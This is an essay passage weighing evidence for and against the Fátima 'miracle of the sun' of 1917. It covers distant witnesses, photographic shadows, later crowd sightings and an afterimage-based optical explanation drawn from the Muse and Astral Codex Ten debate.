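Testimony from people too far away to hear the crowd or share its expectations would be much better evidence. Muse has found several people who said they saw something from elsewhere. The best reports come from Alburitel, about ten miles away, where one group watched from a hill and another from the village. Both groups described a sun that spun, fell and threw out coloured light. But the villagers had expected something to happen in the sky and had prepared smoked glass to look through. The main accounts from the two groups also come from two brothers, who had years to compare their memories.

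Albano Barros was twelve and watching sheep near Minde. Some thirty years later he recalled seeing the sun fall in the direction of Fátima, though the real sun was in the opposite direction. A woman in Leiria who knew about the promised miracle reported a great red flash over the mountains. Muse also cites second-hand reports from beaches 120 km to the south and 160 km to the north, where he thinks nobody would have been expecting a miracle.

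Muse proposes that these people and the crowd saw a glowing object other than the sun, between 1.5 and 3 km above sea level. That can't easily explain the most distant report. From 160 km away, the curvature of the Earth would put a light at an altitude of 3 km less than half a degree above the horizon, and a light at 1.5 km would be below the horizon. The people on the northern beach reportedly saw the sun rotate, and the real sun was high in the southern sky. If the report is accurate, they were probably staring at the sun, which is better evidence for an illusion than for Muse's object.

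In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Fatima*, Alexander is also troubled by how few distant witnesses there are. The evidence from whole towns consists of one or two reports, often second-hand. A woman whose car was stuck in a ditch a few miles from Fátima saw nothing unusual. Muse replies that it was raining, that high ground probably blocked her view, and that investigators made little effort to find distant witnesses. Alexander admits he can't fully explain the reports from Alburitel and Minde.

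### Shadows and wet clothes

Judah Bento Ruah photographed the crowd for the newspaper *O Século*, but his pictures don't show the sky, as Eukaryote Writes Blog (2025) points out. Philippe Dalleur, a priest with a doctorate in applied sciences, studied the shadows in one photograph and concluded that the light came from lower in the sky than the sun, which stood about 42 degrees above the horizon. According to Muse, a dozen shadows point to the same source.

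Mark Grant, a doctoral student in mathematics, tested Dalleur's method on two images of a similar scene. It gave the right height for the sun under a clear sky, but was wrong by 15 to 20 degrees when bright clouds also lit the scene. Dalleur answers that clouds that bright would have blurred the shadows, and that some shadows in the 1917 photograph are sharp. Grant finds them unclear. Expectation can still affect how someone traces a faint shadow in an old photograph, even though it can't affect the camera. Separate measurements by several analysts who didn't know what the picture was would be more useful than further debate between Grant and Dalleur.

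Many witnesses also said that their soaked clothes had dried within minutes, which an optical illusion could not cause. Nobody weighed a coat before and after, and Alexander suggests that people are poor judges of how wet they are and how fast cloth should dry. Muse thinks that marks on a boy's trousers in the same photograph show where a jacket shielded the cloth from a burst of heat, while Grant suspects that the marks are a flaw in the photograph.

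### Other crowds

Alexander's main contribution was to look for similar events. He found at least ten, several of which appear in *Medjugorje*, an Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki page that partially copies his first post. The table lists four of them and a Buddhist case he described in March 2026.

| Place and date | Size of crowd | Who reported a strange sun |
|---|---|---|
| Heroldsbach, Germany, 1949 | 10,000 | About 100 people left testimony. Most saw it spin, but they disagreed about its colour |
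| Necedah, Wisconsin, 1950 | 50,000–100,000 | Several people, though the *Washington Post* reported that observers saw nothing unusual |
| Lubbock, Texas, 1988 | 10,000 | 186 of the 247 people who gave statements saw it spin |
| Dhammakaya Temple, Bangkok, 1998 | 20,000 | Several people, some of whom also saw a golden monk |
| Benin City, Nigeria, 2017 | 30,000 | About ten people in one field left testimony, but there are no reports from the rest of the city |

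The Catholic Church rejected the visions at Heroldsbach and Necedah. A believer who accepts those verdicts must also accept that large crowds can report a spinning sun without a miracle. The chance of a cue that produces such reports is therefore far higher than one in a million per crowd, at least when the crowd is waiting for a sign from heaven.

But most of these crowds already knew the story of Fátima, and the one at Benin City had gathered to mark its centenary. Their reports show that the story can make people see or report a spinning sun, but the crowd of 1917 didn't have that story to imitate. The Bangkok crowd was Buddhist, so it had less reason to copy a Catholic miracle. Someone cried out that the temple's founder was in the sky with the sun at his heart, and others then saw the sun rotate and turn pink, blue and gold. They could look at it comfortably for about 20 minutes. The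 temple's followers practise picturing a Buddha with a crystal ball inside him, which may explain the vision of the founder but not the spinning. The case still needs better documentation, because the researcher who found it hadn't located any newspaper coverage from the time.

Domingos Pinto Coelho, a Catholic lawyer and politician, saw the miracle on 13 October. Soon afterwards he looked at the sun through similar cloud in Lisbon, and wrote that he saw the same colours and rotation. Muse cites a historian who thought Coelho was exaggerating to play devil's advocate. He also cites a woman who had been at Fátima and saw the sun rotate and change colour a week later in Torres Novas, but said it was quite different from what she had seen at Fátima. Muse thinks both were experiencing ordinary effects of staring at the sun. This concedes that an ordinary sun could appear to spin and change colour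 to people who had seen the miracle.

The columnist Ross Douthat objects that a real miracle might well inspire false imitations. He is right that the later cases don't refute the first one. But they make an illusion more probable than it would be if Fátima were unique, and Muse has to explain why the light was visible for miles in 1917 but only to people in one field in 2017. Muse replies that God need not use the same method each time. Nobody can disprove that, but it would fit any pattern of sightings, so the actual pattern gives it little support.

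### Khomeini's face in the moon

Alexander had argued that there were no confirmed cases of a "mass hallucination" on the scale of Fátima. Hanania thought an episode from the Iranian revolution of 1978 came close. A rumour spread that an old woman in the holy city of Qom had a vision that the faithful would see the face of the exiled religious leader Ayatollah Khomeini in the next full moon. According to an account Alexander quotes, millions of people then saw it, cheered from the rooftops and handed out sweets. Even a communist journal wrote that a few doubters "cannot deny what a whole nation has seen with its own eyes".

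The account puts the event on 27 November, but the moon had been full on the 14th and was a thin crescent by then. A second wave of sightings, on 13 January, did fall on a full moon. "Millions" is an impression rather than a count. People said that only "miscreants and bastards" would fail to see the face, so anyone who couldn't see it had a good reason to keep quiet.

Seeing a face in the moon's dark patches is also easier than seeing the sun spin, although Alexander tried and couldn't see the face. The Iranian case shows how a rumour can shape the way a crowd interprets what it sees, but it doesn't explain the movement and colours reported at Fátima. One of Alexander's readers described an experiment that comes closer to explaining them. UFO enthusiasts who hoped to see a flying saucer watched a fixed, single-coloured light at ground level for thirty seconds and reported a multicoloured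 object moving high in the sky.

### Two people watching the same sun

Pilgrims have reported spinning suns at Medjugorje, in Bosnia, since six children there began reporting visions of the Virgin Mary in 1981. Alexander went in April 2026 to find out how many people saw the miracle, but hardly anyone would talk to him. A shopkeeper who had lived there for twenty years had never seen anything unusual in the sun, and a hotel clerk had heard only vague rumours. Andrew Brown, who writes for the Church Times, saw nothing strange in the sky there in 1993.

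Visitors often say that one person notices the sun first and then everybody sees it. Alexander planned to test this by pointing at the sun at 6:35 one evening and pretending to his wife that he could see the miracle. At 6:33 she grabbed him by the shoulder and pointed at the sun. She said that it had become a disc she could look at without pain, and that it was changing colour and pulsing. This lasted about thirty seconds. Afterwards her eyes were watering, and she had a white spot in her vision for several minutes.

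Alexander stood next to her and looked at the same sun, which was partly behind thin cloud. It was too bright for him to look at for more than a few seconds. He thought the afterimages were a little odd, but wouldn't have thought so if she hadn't said anything.

These two conflicting reports are better evidence about the cause than thousands of matching ones could be. Suppose that 98% of people looking at a real change in the sun would notice it. The chance that exactly one of two people would notice it is then about 4%. If the change was in the eye and affected half of those who looked, the chance is 50%. The disagreement therefore favours an effect in the eye by about 13 to 1. Videos from Medjugorje also support this explanation, because they show excited crowds under a sun that looks normal, or one whose changes look like a camera adjusting its exposure.

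### How the sun might seem to spin

Alexander and his wife worked out an explanation in four steps:

1. Thin cloud makes the sun dim enough to look at, and bright cloud around it makes it seem dimmer still. People who are hoping for a miracle are surprised that it doesn't hurt, so they keep looking.
2. The sun is still bright enough to leave an afterimage, which lies directly over the disc and changes between yellow, blue and pink. The sun itself seems to change colour.
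3. The eyes constantly make small movements of about one degree, twice the width of the sun. These leave a ring of overlapping afterimages around the disc, each at a different stage of fading, so the edge seems to flicker and writhe.
4. Prolonged staring temporarily distorts colour vision, and the whole landscape takes on a tint.

Some evidence supports parts of this. Ophthalmologists recognize temporary colour distortion, and Corvaglia, a critic of Medjugorje, describes a professor named Meessen who stared at the sun to test such effects. Alexander asked readers what they had seen when they stared at the sun, and several remembered a silver disc with a swirling edge, including some who had never heard of Fátima. Their accounts were the most striking of 45 replies to a public appeal, so they show that the effect exists but not how common it is.

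The account is weakest on the spinning, which Alexander attributes to people's general tendency to see complicated circular patterns as rotating. He admits he is unhappy with this explanation. His wife saw no spinning and no tinted landscape, and she was looking at an evening sun rather than one near its highest point. No witness at Fátima is known to have mentioned an afterimage or damaged eyes, whereas doctors have treated visitors to Medjugorje for retinal burns. Alexander suggests that the sun seemed to fall because the bright area around it changed size. He attributes the reports of drying clothes and holy figures to details that people in shock often add to their memories.

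Muse's best objection is that the midday sun is too bright to stare at comfortably. He estimates its brightness at about a billion candelas per square metre, and the most a varied crowd could comfortably stare at as around 10,000. Cloud would have had to dim the sun 100,000-fold, but fifteen witnesses described the cloud as broken or passing, and some said the sun stood in clear sky. Muse also argues that a sun dim enough to be comfortable would be too dim to produce strange colours. Two witnesses said they saw the colours on people and trees without having looked at the sun.

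The arithmetic supports Muse more than Alexander's reply suggests. Cloud with an optical depth of τ lets through a fraction e^(−τ) of the sun's direct light. Alexander, using a chatbot's estimate, proposes thin cloud with a depth of 2 or 3 that many people wouldn't have noticed. At a depth of 3, 5% of the light gets through, leaving the sun at 50 million candelas per square metre, 5,000 times Muse's limit. Dimming it to that limit of 10,000 would take a depth of 11.5.

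But Muse's limit may be wrong for people who are determined to look. In a small poll by Alexander, 13 of 16 people said they had comfortably seen a sharp solar disc through cloud. Some pilgrims describe looking at the sun without pain in a clear sky. Corvaglia quotes a passage from a René Laurentin book in which someone stares at a "still dazzling sun" and it at once turns into a grey-white disc with a bright ring around it. If the eye itself can make the sun look dull within seconds, the cloud doesn't have to account for all the dimming. Researchers could test this with an artificial light at safe levels, though they would probably struggle to reproduce the brightness of the sun or the mood of a crowd expecting a miracle.

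### Witness number 501

Before the trip, Alexander told his wife that anyone who clearly saw the sun change colour and whirl around would have to become a Catholic. She disagreed, pointing out that he had already read roughly 500 descriptions of this, many by people who found it vivid and utterly convincing, and he wasn't a Catholic. His own sighting would be the 501st, she argued, so either the first 500 should have converted him or one more shouldn't.

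Alexander answered that he knew his own mind better than he knew theirs. A stage hypnotist had failed to affect him, and he had never seen anything unreal on hallucinogenic drugs. This resistance matters only if it extends to the kind of illusion in question. If he had a 95% chance of seeing a real miracle and only a 5% chance of being taken in by an illusion, seeing it himself would have a likelihood ratio of 19, far higher than that of another report from a stranger. But resistance to hypnosis doesn't protect anyone from afterimages. If the illusion would affect him as easily as it affects most people, his own experience would barely favour a miracle.

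Seeing something yourself rules out the possibility that other people invented or exaggerated it, but Alexander had already dismissed that possibility because he had 500 reports. A vivid experience also doesn't show what caused it. One of his readers saw the sun spin at Medjugorje while still a believer. That reader is now an atheist but remains certain that it was no illusion.

An eyewitness can make checks that a reader of testimony can't, such as asking other people what they see, testing whether the colours move with their own gaze, or trying again somewhere else. A week or two after the trip, at home in California, Alexander noticed similar cloud just before a rainstorm and called his wife outside. She saw the whole effect again, although there was no shrine, crowd or promised miracle.
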